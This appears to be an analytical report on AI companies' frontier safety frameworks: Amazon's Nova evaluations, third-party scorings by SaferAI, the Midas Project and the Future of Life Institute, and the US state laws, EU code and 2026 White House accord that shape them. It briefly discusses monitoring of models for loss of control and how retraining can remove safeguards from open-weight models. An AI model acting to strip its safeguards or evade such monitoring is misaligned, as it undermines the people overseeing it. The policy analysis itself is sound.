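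*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of what was then Amazon's most capable model. Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, asked it 120 biology questions. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. Its answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, and Amazon declared it safe for release.

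The decision was consistent with the framework, which requires little below its threshold. Amazon put the model's failure rate on questions it should have refused at 61 per cent, but the framework required no additional safeguards because these apply only once a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind, by contrast, sets alert levels below its thresholds.

The hacking tests did not fully follow Amazon's own method. In one exercise, content filters stopped the model before it could produce a working exploit, and the paper treated this as a limit on the model's practical abilities. A maximal capability evaluation is supposed to show what the model could do without such filters. The testers also scored only one response to each challenge, although an attacker could try many times.

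A second evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), was more rigorous and reported a Nemesys study with nearly 800 participants. The model stayed below the overall threshold but gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks, so Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for that subject. This was good conduct, because Amazon's framework did not require it to act. METR reviewed the results on automated AI research in both evaluations, but it was not fully independent, because it had given Amazon feedback on the framework.

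Neither model was a hard test of the framework. Even with guidance, Nova 2.0 Lite solved only 15 per cent of the Cybench hacking challenges, far fewer than Mistral's Large 4 did later that year. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is a much harder test. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and anyone may run, retrain and redistribute it, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026).

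It is unclear whether Amazon has published an evaluation of Ergo under its framework. In January it promised reports on later Nova models, which do not include Ergo. But Amazon also promises in its framework to provide safety information with every frontier launch, and Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so it can't easily claim an exemption.

An evaluation would matter more for Ergo than for the Nova models because Amazon seems to have designed its framework for models that run on its own servers. Some of its safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and making a model resist malicious retraining, stay with the weights, but the filters and monitoring Amazon added after the radiological finding do not. To apply the framework properly, Amazon would need to test Ergo after trying to train away its refusals, and keep the weights private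 if the result crossed a threshold.

Amazon's baseline might let it avoid that decision. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reported, so Amazon could argue that Ergo adds little to what attackers can already download. That may be true, but the benchmarks can't establish it because they test coding and office work, not help with weapons.

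## How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

METR recorded which elements each framework contains but did not judge how good they are. The Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories in February 2025. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks as percentages. The Future of Life Institute grades leading developers' general safety practices twice a year, and frameworks are one of the six areas it grades.

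### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project was the only one of the three to grade companies against the pledge itself. It assessed each company's policy as written and, where it had evidence, as carried out. Anthropic received the top grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge.

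Six of the original signatories also have no framework on METR's lists, so the Fs probably went to them. If so, four more companies fell short despite publishing frameworks, including Meta and xAI. xAI plainly deserved that verdict, because its draft had placeholders for thresholds. The verdict on Meta is harder to understand, because its framework had thresholds and conditions for stopping. The Midas Project complained that every company's thresholds were vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, so vagueness alone can't explain why Meta failed and others passed.

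The tracker's maker asked readers to treat the grades as one opinionated view and not take them too seriously, but they are the only grades that date from the deadline.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI's method is far more detailed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored each of the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria, 780 scores in all. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings that count equally:

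- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, how it would notice new ones, and how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company accepts, and how it turns that limit into thresholds for its models and standards for its safeguards.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards the company will use, and how it will check that they work and keep working.
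- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, who audits the decisions, and what the public learns.

SaferAI scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, with 0 for no mention and 10 for a bare mention. Wording such as "we may" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so companies can dispute specific scores.

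| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
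| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

No company reaches 50 per cent under any heading. A framework's total also doesn't show how much its scores differ between headings. xAI matches Google DeepMind on identification and analysis, but it has the lowest score of all on treatment because it wrote so little about its safeguards.

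G42's third place should be read with caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. METR, which had no such role, credited G42 with all of METR's nine common elements, which gives the high ranking some independent support. But METR also credited Microsoft with all nine, and SaferAI scored Microsoft six points lower than G42.

SaferAI had published earlier scores in July 2025. According to a news article reposted on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Most of these scores hardly changed afterwards. xAI lost two points after it replaced its draft with the August 2025 framework, which made a firm promise of outside testing optional. Google DeepMind lost marks on several criteria after its September 2025 revision, partly because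 it no longer named the councils that review its decisions. Its total stayed at 20, presumably because additions such as a threshold for harmful manipulation offset the losses.

These scores describe the frameworks of 2025. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May of that year, which still contained the promise to pause. Meta and xAI have also replaced the documents that scored 21 and 16 per cent, respectively. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026, but the institute's report does not include the new scores.

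### How one criterion works

One criterion under risk analysis concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. For full marks, the company must define it clearly in each area of danger. It can do this by describing a scenario it refuses to make possible, or by giving a number of deaths or a sum of money.

Meta scored highest, with 75 per cent, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI got 50 per cent for specifying how many deaths and how much damage count as a catastrophe, though it set no limit for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

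A second criterion requires companies to state a probability as well as a severity. A company could satisfy it by writing, for example, that it will not release a model if it puts the yearly chance of the model contributing to an attack with a thousand deaths above one in 100,000. No company had written anything like this. OpenAI scored 10 per cent because it gave a rough size for severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions) but gave no probability. SaferAI combined these results with scores for how each company had arrived at its limit. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance overall, with 22 per cent.

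The scores for Meta and Google DeepMind reflect a real difference, because a reader of Meta's document learns what the company is trying to prevent. xAI's score of 50 per cent is too high, because the company's figures describe a catastrophe but do not work as a threshold for a model.

The scores for promises to halt development also don't reflect how strong the promises were. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all received 50 per cent, the highest score given. Anthropic's policy at the time ruled out training a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in an emergency, which is optional and concerns a system already in use. Microsoft and G42, which had set conditions for halting both development and deployment, scored 25 per cent or less.

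### What the best existing practices would score

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18, if it copied the best practice on each criterion from whichever company had it.

The leading developers would have to borrow from some unlikely places. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI:

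- G42 scored 90 per cent on external review for promising yearly outside audits of its compliance.
- Microsoft scored 90 per cent for explaining how its framework fits into the company's wider governance.
- Amazon scored 74 per cent for nearly three pages of detail on how it protects model weights.
- Nvidia scored 75 per cent on emergency procedures, partly for promising regular safety drills.

Companies could gain most by copying each other's governance practices. Combining the best practices from the frameworks would score 75 per cent in governance, where the median company scores 20, but only 39 per cent in risk analysis, where the median is 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have neglected governance practices that already exist, whereas for risk analysis nobody may have developed good methods yet. This explanation is persuasive, because banks have long had risk officers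 and internal auditors, and AI companies can appoint them without any new science. Estimating the chance that a chatbot will help somebody start an epidemic is much harder.

The 54 per cent figure may overstate what one company could promise and keep. A developer far behind the frontier can easily make an ambitious promise because it may never have to act on it, a possibility Stelling and colleagues raise themselves. Naver, for example, promises an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. A leading developer on this schedule would have to evaluate models that are actually dangerous several times a year, while rivals were releasing theirs. This concern is much weaker for G42's audits, which would cost a large company very little compared with training a model.

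### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement, whereas SaferAI relies on a checklist. For the July 2026 edition of its Index, the institute collected evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators and sent it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. The experts graded companies in the subjects they knew, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points), and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each of the six subjects, then averaged the subject scores to get an overall score.

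The institute's own reviewers graded the frameworks, but they used SaferAI's four headings and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected. The two reviews are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The table shows the results for the seven Seoul signatories in the Future of Life Institute's Index, alongside the December 2025 grades from the previous edition. Mistral was first included in 2026.

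| Company | Frameworks, Dec 2025 | Frameworks, July 2026 | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D+ | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | – | F | – | F (0.33) |

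The institute's report gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+ in one passage and C on the scorecard. The scorecard must be right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is a negligible change of three hundredths of a point. xAI's fall of about half a point is substantial, and so is Meta's rise, which moved it from sixth place to fourth.

Anthropic's average grade for its framework rose, surprisingly, from C+ to B- even though the company withdrew its unconditional promise to pause between the two editions. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers praised Anthropic's detailed definitions and thresholds, and its provisions for outside review of its risk reports. Those are real improvements, but in the single grade they outweighed the loss of the promise closest to paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge.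 The panel's membership also changed slightly between editions, which could account for part of such a small rise.

The lowest grades don't reliably show which companies kept their Seoul commitments. Z.ai has no published framework and got a D-, partly because it had signed pledges and had a safety team. xAI had published and revised a framework, and got a D. Publishing therefore seems to have raised xAI's score only three tenths of a point above Z.ai's, although both companies had promised to publish a framework. Mistral signed the same pledge as Z.ai and also published no framework, but got an F.

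The Future of Life Institute lists four editions of the Index since November 2024, and no newer one appears to have come out by early December 2026. The July grades use evidence up to 3 June, so they do not reflect OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, Anthropic's declaration in November, or Mistral's release of Large 4.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

Anthropic comes first in all three reviews, and OpenAI comes second in both SaferAI's ranking and the Index. Companies without a framework score poorly in every review that includes them. The Midas Project worked separately and judged companies by the text of the pledge, so Anthropic's lead does not depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria.

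SaferAI and the Index rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. SaferAI puts Meta ahead by 21 per cent to 20, while the Index gives Google DeepMind the better grade for its framework, C to C-, and a much higher overall score, 2.01 to 1.32. The gap in SaferAI's scores is less than one point before rounding. Meta leads by six points on risk analysis and three on governance, and Google DeepMind leads by seven on risk treatment.

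SaferAI graded only the wording of the frameworks, and Meta's wording was firmer than Google DeepMind's in 2025. Meta described specific threat scenarios and explained how it would monitor models after release, whereas Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index's reviewers read newer versions of both documents and could choose how much weight to give each part. They admired how Google DeepMind matches security levels to dangers, but thought Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks was inadequate.

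The overall scores differ more because the Index also covers safety research, testing, harm to users and similar matters. Stein-Perlman's site, AI Lab Watch, is similarly broad, and according to Stelling and colleagues it gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Meta therefore had a slightly better document than Google DeepMind in 2025 but a weaker record. Judging by the documents alone, Meta's 2026 rewrite has probably widened its lead on thresholds, though the Index's reviewers were not persuaded.

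In SaferAI's scores, the early publishers average 29 per cent and the nine later publishers average 16 per cent. The early publishers are 13 points ahead but 71 points short of full marks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI score clearly higher than the later publishers. Google DeepMind, also an early publisher, scores below G42 and Meta, which published later.

The Index's scores are less lopsided. For frameworks, the three early publishers average about 2.3 points, while Meta and xAI, the only later publishers it covers, average 1.35. That puts the early publishers about one letter grade ahead of the later ones and about two short of an A+. Both reviews put the leaders further from the top of the scale than from the companies behind them. The distance to the top depends heavily on the scale, because an expert panel can give a B- for being good by the industry's standards, while SaferAI's checklist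 gives no credit for that.

### Documents and conduct

The most common objection to such scores, which SaferAI accepts, is that they measure what companies write. SaferAI used to include model cards and research papers, but dropped them because large companies publish more of them and the cards vary too much to compare fairly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring what companies write may underrate a company with good private practices and overrate one that makes detailed promises but doesn't keep them.

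xAI is an example of the second kind. It scored 75 per cent for promising to publish information about its risks, as high as any company. The promise was in its August 2025 framework, and a month earlier it had released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft contained a similar promise. Google DeepMind scored 25 per cent on the same criterion because its framework makes no firm commitment, even though it does publish model cards, sometimes late.

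SaferAI also scores whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. It gave Meta 50 per cent for its qualitative thresholds, a joint top score, although hardly any model could have reached the Critical threshold.

The objection is weaker against the Index, whose other subjects cover companies' conduct. The "risk assessment" subject grades the tests that companies ran on their current models. All three early publishers got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai and Mistral failed. The institute learned from its survey that outside testing of an OpenAI model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which a review of OpenAI's framework would not have revealed.

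The institute can't verify what companies report, and it admits it struggles to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI and Mistral did not, so their low grades partly reflect missing answers. That penalty is mostly fair, since both had promised transparency in paragraph VII of the pledge.

Scoring a company's documents is a reasonable way to judge whether it kept its Seoul promise. The pledge required a published framework with particular contents, and reviewers can only check those contents by reading it. The scores mislead readers who take them as a measure of how safe the company's models are.

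### Standards from other industries and countries

SaferAI deliberately chose a high standard. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and say the low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They defend the comparison by arguing that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents as airlines did, because some accidents might be irreversible. The standard came from a proposal, not a neutral body, and the proposal's lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the paper that applies it.

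The defence is reasonable, but the percentages do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. A quarter of the marks are for governance, including a risk officer, a risk committee and internal audits. A company can provide the named roles and sufficient resources pledged in paragraph VI without having any of these. It could satisfy all eight paragraphs and still score below 50 per cent, so Microsoft's 18 per cent doesn't mean that it kept less than a fifth of its promise.

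The overlap is closest in risk analysis, because paragraph II of the pledge requires thresholds and an explanation of how the company chose them. The companies' best practices, combined, also score lowest in this area. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds, and all twelve did for numerical standards that their safeguards against misuse must meet. The pledge does not require numbers, so omitting them does not break its wording, but without numbers outsiders have little to check.

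Another complaint is that the scoring reflects Western norms. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing overall grades, but cautioned that it was scoring self-governance and information-sharing, which it called "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It has since given reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each subject, including voluntary standards on identifying risks. This is a fair way to handle the problem, though reviewers were free to ignore the summaries. The complaint has little force against Zhipu AI's framework grade, because the company volunteered to publish a framework.

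### The panel's judgement

Reviewers on the Index's panel could disagree about whether a missing threshold is a fatal flaw or a detail. The institute does not publish individual grades, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI avoids that problem by using fixed weights. Its researchers still had to use judgement to choose the weights, but readers can see every choice and recalculate the result.

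The institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Some of the Index's indicators reflect these views, including whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. Both indicators belong to the "information sharing" subject and do not affect the grades for frameworks.

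A panel of experts worried about catastrophe will probably grade every company severely, so the absolute grades deserve some caution. The panel's views seem less likely to explain the ranking. Fearing catastrophe gives a reviewer no reason to rank OpenAI above Google DeepMind, and the Midas Project and SaferAI also put Anthropic first. But both groups share many of the institute's concerns, and no comparable scoring by sceptics of catastrophic risk seems to exist.

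Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. It also argued that open models allow independent scrutiny and are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and a developer that releases the weights can do little about that. But this indicator counts towards "current harms", and Mistral got an F for its framework because it had not published one. Amazon, Nvidia and Meta have all released open-weight models and published frameworks. Outsiders can examine Mistral's models once they are public, but by then the company can no longer withdraw them.

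The institute made a clearer mistake with xAI by grading its framework of 20 August 2025, which xAI had replaced on 30 December, five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The reviewers criticised xAI for having no audit body, apparently without seeing its December promise that risk owners would audit compliance. This probably made little difference to xAI's D grade, because these audits are internal and the company had kept the same two thresholds.

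xAI issued another version on 30 June 2026, after the cut-off but before the Index came out. It would have been harder to grade, because xAI had added a commitment on development and dropped both thresholds. A reviewer who cared most about promises to stop might have raised the grade, and one who cared most about measurable limits might have lowered it.

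## Whether the pledge, rivals' example or law produced the frameworks

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. They may plausibly have done so to copy careful rivals, to meet a public deadline or to obey a law. Scoring the frameworks doesn't explain why the companies wrote them.

If companies were copying rivals, frameworks should have spread gradually from Anthropic to its closest competitors, and some companies that never signed the pledge should also have published them. If the pledge's deadline was the cause, publications should cluster just before the Paris summit, and only signatories should have published. If law was the cause, companies should have published or rewritten frameworks when a law took effect and borrowed its definitions, while companies the law didn't cover should not have changed anything.

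### What the dates show

Rivals' example best fits the early frameworks. No law or pledge required one when Anthropic published in September 2023 or when OpenAI followed three months later. But both companies may instead have been taking advice from METR, which had proposed such policies that year. Google DeepMind dated its first version four days before the Seoul announcement, so the coming pledge probably influenced its timing.

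Copying rivals explains little of what happened after that. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could have followed Anthropic at any time in 2024, but none did. Seven of the original signatories published frameworks after the pledge. Naver did so in June 2024, and the other six (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI) in February 2025. No law required a framework that month. Meta and Amazon both tied their documents to the Seoul commitments, and it is hard to see why xAI would have posted an unfinished draft on the day the summit opened except to meet the deadline.

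All twelve companies in METR's comparison had signed the pledge, which also suggests that its deadline prompted the frameworks. But the governments approached companies that were already likely to write one. Magic and Nvidia signed only three days before the summit, so they may have signed because they had a document ready.

Chinese companies allow a rough comparison between signatories and non-signatories. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, but none of the five has published a framework, so in China, at least, the pledge was not enough to produce one.

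The prospect of regulation may also have contributed to the rush of frameworks in February 2025. California's legislature had passed a strict safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and although the governor vetoed it, companies could expect another attempt. The European Union was already drafting its code of practice. A company that expected to need a framework soon would have found it easier to publish one in time for the Paris summit. But expected regulation cannot explain why so many companies chose the same month, and it only weakly explains the frameworks from Naver and G42, whose main markets are outside California and the EU.

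No signatory appears to have published its first framework since March 2025. The later dates are all revisions, and law is much more important in explaining them.

### What the laws and the EU code require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on their websites, according to the bill digest reproduced by CalMatters.

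The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from internal use. The company chooses the thresholds itself, and the law does not require it to stop developing a model that crosses one. The company must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and give reasons when it materially changes its framework.

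California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Lawmakers amended the bill to reduce the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the fine matters less than the legal duty and the publicity. The same amendments removed risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public view, and the state receives confidential summaries instead.

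Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to the Californian law. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Illinois went further on verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law is modelled on those of California and New York, according to Dougherty (2026), in WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Its main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. An auditor could compare a company's conduct with its framework.

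The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to write a framework with tiers of risk, assess four specified dangers (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), and proceed with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety. That last rule is very close to paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge.

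| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Publication of the framework | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Required | No mandatory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Required | No mandatory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Modelled on the Californian and New York laws | Yearly independent audit |
| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary; the AI Act's duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later | The regulator receives it; the public gets a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

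Congress could still override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what the White House called an inconsistent set of state rules, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026) described a House draft that would override such laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override them, but would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers. Congress does not appear to have passed either.

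### Four companies as tests

xAI gives the clearest evidence that law shaped a framework. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated two days before SB 53 took effect, states that it complies with the law and quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI also added a review before extensive internal use, which SB 53 calls for. The framework cites the Frontier Model Forum's advice on adversarial testing too, so rivals had some influence on the text.

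The EU code seems to have shaped xAI's June 2026 rewrite of its framework. xAI had signed only the code's safety chapter, in the summer of 2025, and the rewrite uses that chapter's four risk areas, its tiers and its rule about acceptable risk. The code is probably also why xAI promised for the first time in its framework to cover development as well as release, more than two years after it had made the same promise in Seoul.

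The code does not require companies to publish their tiers, however, and xAI removed its two public thresholds in the same rewrite. Signing the code may also explain part of xAI's August 2025 framework, which appeared less than three weeks after the AI Act's duties began, but the criticism of Grok 4 in July is an equally good explanation.

None of this shows that law made xAI's models safer. Under SB 53, the company could still keep the MASK limit that one of its models had already failed to meet.

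**Meta** may not have improved its framework voluntarily. It declined to sign the EU code in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Nine months later it published a better framework, with lower triggers for its risk levels. By then SB 53 had applied to Meta for three months, and the AI Act still applied to it even though it had refused the code.

Several of Meta's changes match California's SB 53. The new framework covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the law. It adds loss of control, which falls within the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Meta also offers authorities summaries of the risks from internal use. Other improvements, such as the 75 per cent trigger for harder hacking tests and the lower bar for a High rating, have no counterpart in the law. Those may be explained by criticism of the old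 text, the example of rivals, or Meta's need for workable rules before it released Muse Spark.

Meta's case shows that a company can improve its framework without signing the code, but not what Meta would have done without any law.

Mistral signed the whole EU code, but the code does not require it to publish its framework. SB 53 does require publication, but Mistral has probably been too small to be covered. If Mistral's 2026 revenue passes $500 million and Large 4 took more than 10^26 operations to train, the law's main duties should apply to the company in 2027. If Mistral published a framework then, it would be strong evidence that legal duties get companies to publish when the pledge did not.

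Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but not the EU code, and its revenue is well below California's limit. It has published no framework, as would be expected if law produced the frameworks. However, the EU's AI Act can apply to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, so Z.ai is not entirely outside Western law.

The behaviour of rivals explains Z.ai's lack of a framework equally well. Its closest competitors, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have no frameworks either, so a company that copies its rivals would also publish nothing. Differences in Chinese regulation and corporate habits make the effect of Western law even harder to isolate.

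The pledge's deadline probably led most of the later publishers to write their first frameworks. Law has since probably prompted several revisions and made it risky for the largest companies to withdraw their frameworks. Rivals' example explains the documents' general form better than their timing. It may also have spread weaker promises, since Meta softened its rule on stopping development soon after Anthropic did.

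SB 53 might encourage weaker promises. California's attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so a lawyer would advise the company to remove any promise it may not keep. Suppose a company has promised to halt training whenever a model helps more than one tester in ten break into a secure network. If the model helps two in ten and the company continues training, it has broken California law, but it would not have done so if it had promised only to "review the result". Anthropic, Meta and xAI all removed a firm promise or a public number in the first six months of 2026. There is no direct evidence that legal advice influenced any of them, and Anthropic gave a different reason, the risk of being the only company to pause.

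### Evidence from the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, before the Seoul pledge, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, on subjects such as adversarial testing, security for model weights and public reporting. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the sixteen companies had kept the commitments.

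The researchers took 30 short passages from the commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no question. They searched each company's own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, for evidence that it had done what the passage described, and excluded press reports and leaks. A company got a point only if the evidence was sufficient, so one that kept a promise in private scored the same as one that ignored it.

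OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The average was 53 per cent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

That last result unexpectedly supports the deadline explanation. Meta, Nvidia and Cohere were among the eleven, so the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence of how they protected weights at the end of 2024. By March 2025 all three had published frameworks that covered the subject. The Seoul pledge seems to have prompted them to write about it, though they may have been protecting their weights all along.

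The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. All six have published safety frameworks, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories. Belonging to an industry body may make companies more likely to keep their word, perhaps because members learn from each other and don't want to fall behind.

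The study can't establish that. All six members were also among the seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, so they had at least two months longer than the others to act. Wang and colleagues point out this overlap. Comparing the members with Inflection, the only other early signatory, could in principle separate the effect of signing early from the effect of membership. But Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so Inflection's lower score is very weak evidence about either.

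Frontier Model Forum members are also large developers with safety staff and many public documents to search. Several of the other companies mainly build products on models or sell services around them, and the researchers concede that some commitments, such as weight security, do not suit these companies. Membership may also have raised scores directly, because four of the 30 questions concern sharing information about risks, including whether the company has a forum for doing so, which the Frontier Model Forum provides.

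The study by Wang and colleagues recommended specific commitments and public evidence that companies had kept them. The Seoul pledge partly met these recommendations. It required a document by a set date, so it was clear that Mistral and Z.ai had failed. It set no comparable requirement for conduct, and the companies that published later have much weaker records there.

### The White House accord of September 2026

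On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed another voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, confirm that xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the White House listed SpaceX as the participant in December.

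All six companies that signed the accord had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. The other fourteen Seoul signatories did not join. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House lunch where executives agreed on the accord, but that neither company signed.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that break into outside systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes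 any problems.

The accord is stronger than the Seoul pledge on oversight because it calls for an outside auditor, whereas Paragraph VIII of the pledge did not oblige companies to involve outsiders. It is weaker on substance because its four parts include no published framework, no thresholds and no promise to stop. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works and still have no standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, unless the company's own framework supplies one.

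Neither pledge has penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Nobody called the companies to account in Paris, whereas a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the accord. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates with them.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline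 for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, much as xAI met the Seoul deadline by posting a draft.

The accord's origins make it hard to treat as purely voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly proposed it and circulated the draft after a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. This was about two weeks after the press had described the Senate draft, which included a power to block models. Executives may have hoped that a pledge would make such a law seem unnecessary, although that motive was not reported. Illinois had already required yearly audits by law, so some of the six may soon need an outside auditor anyway.
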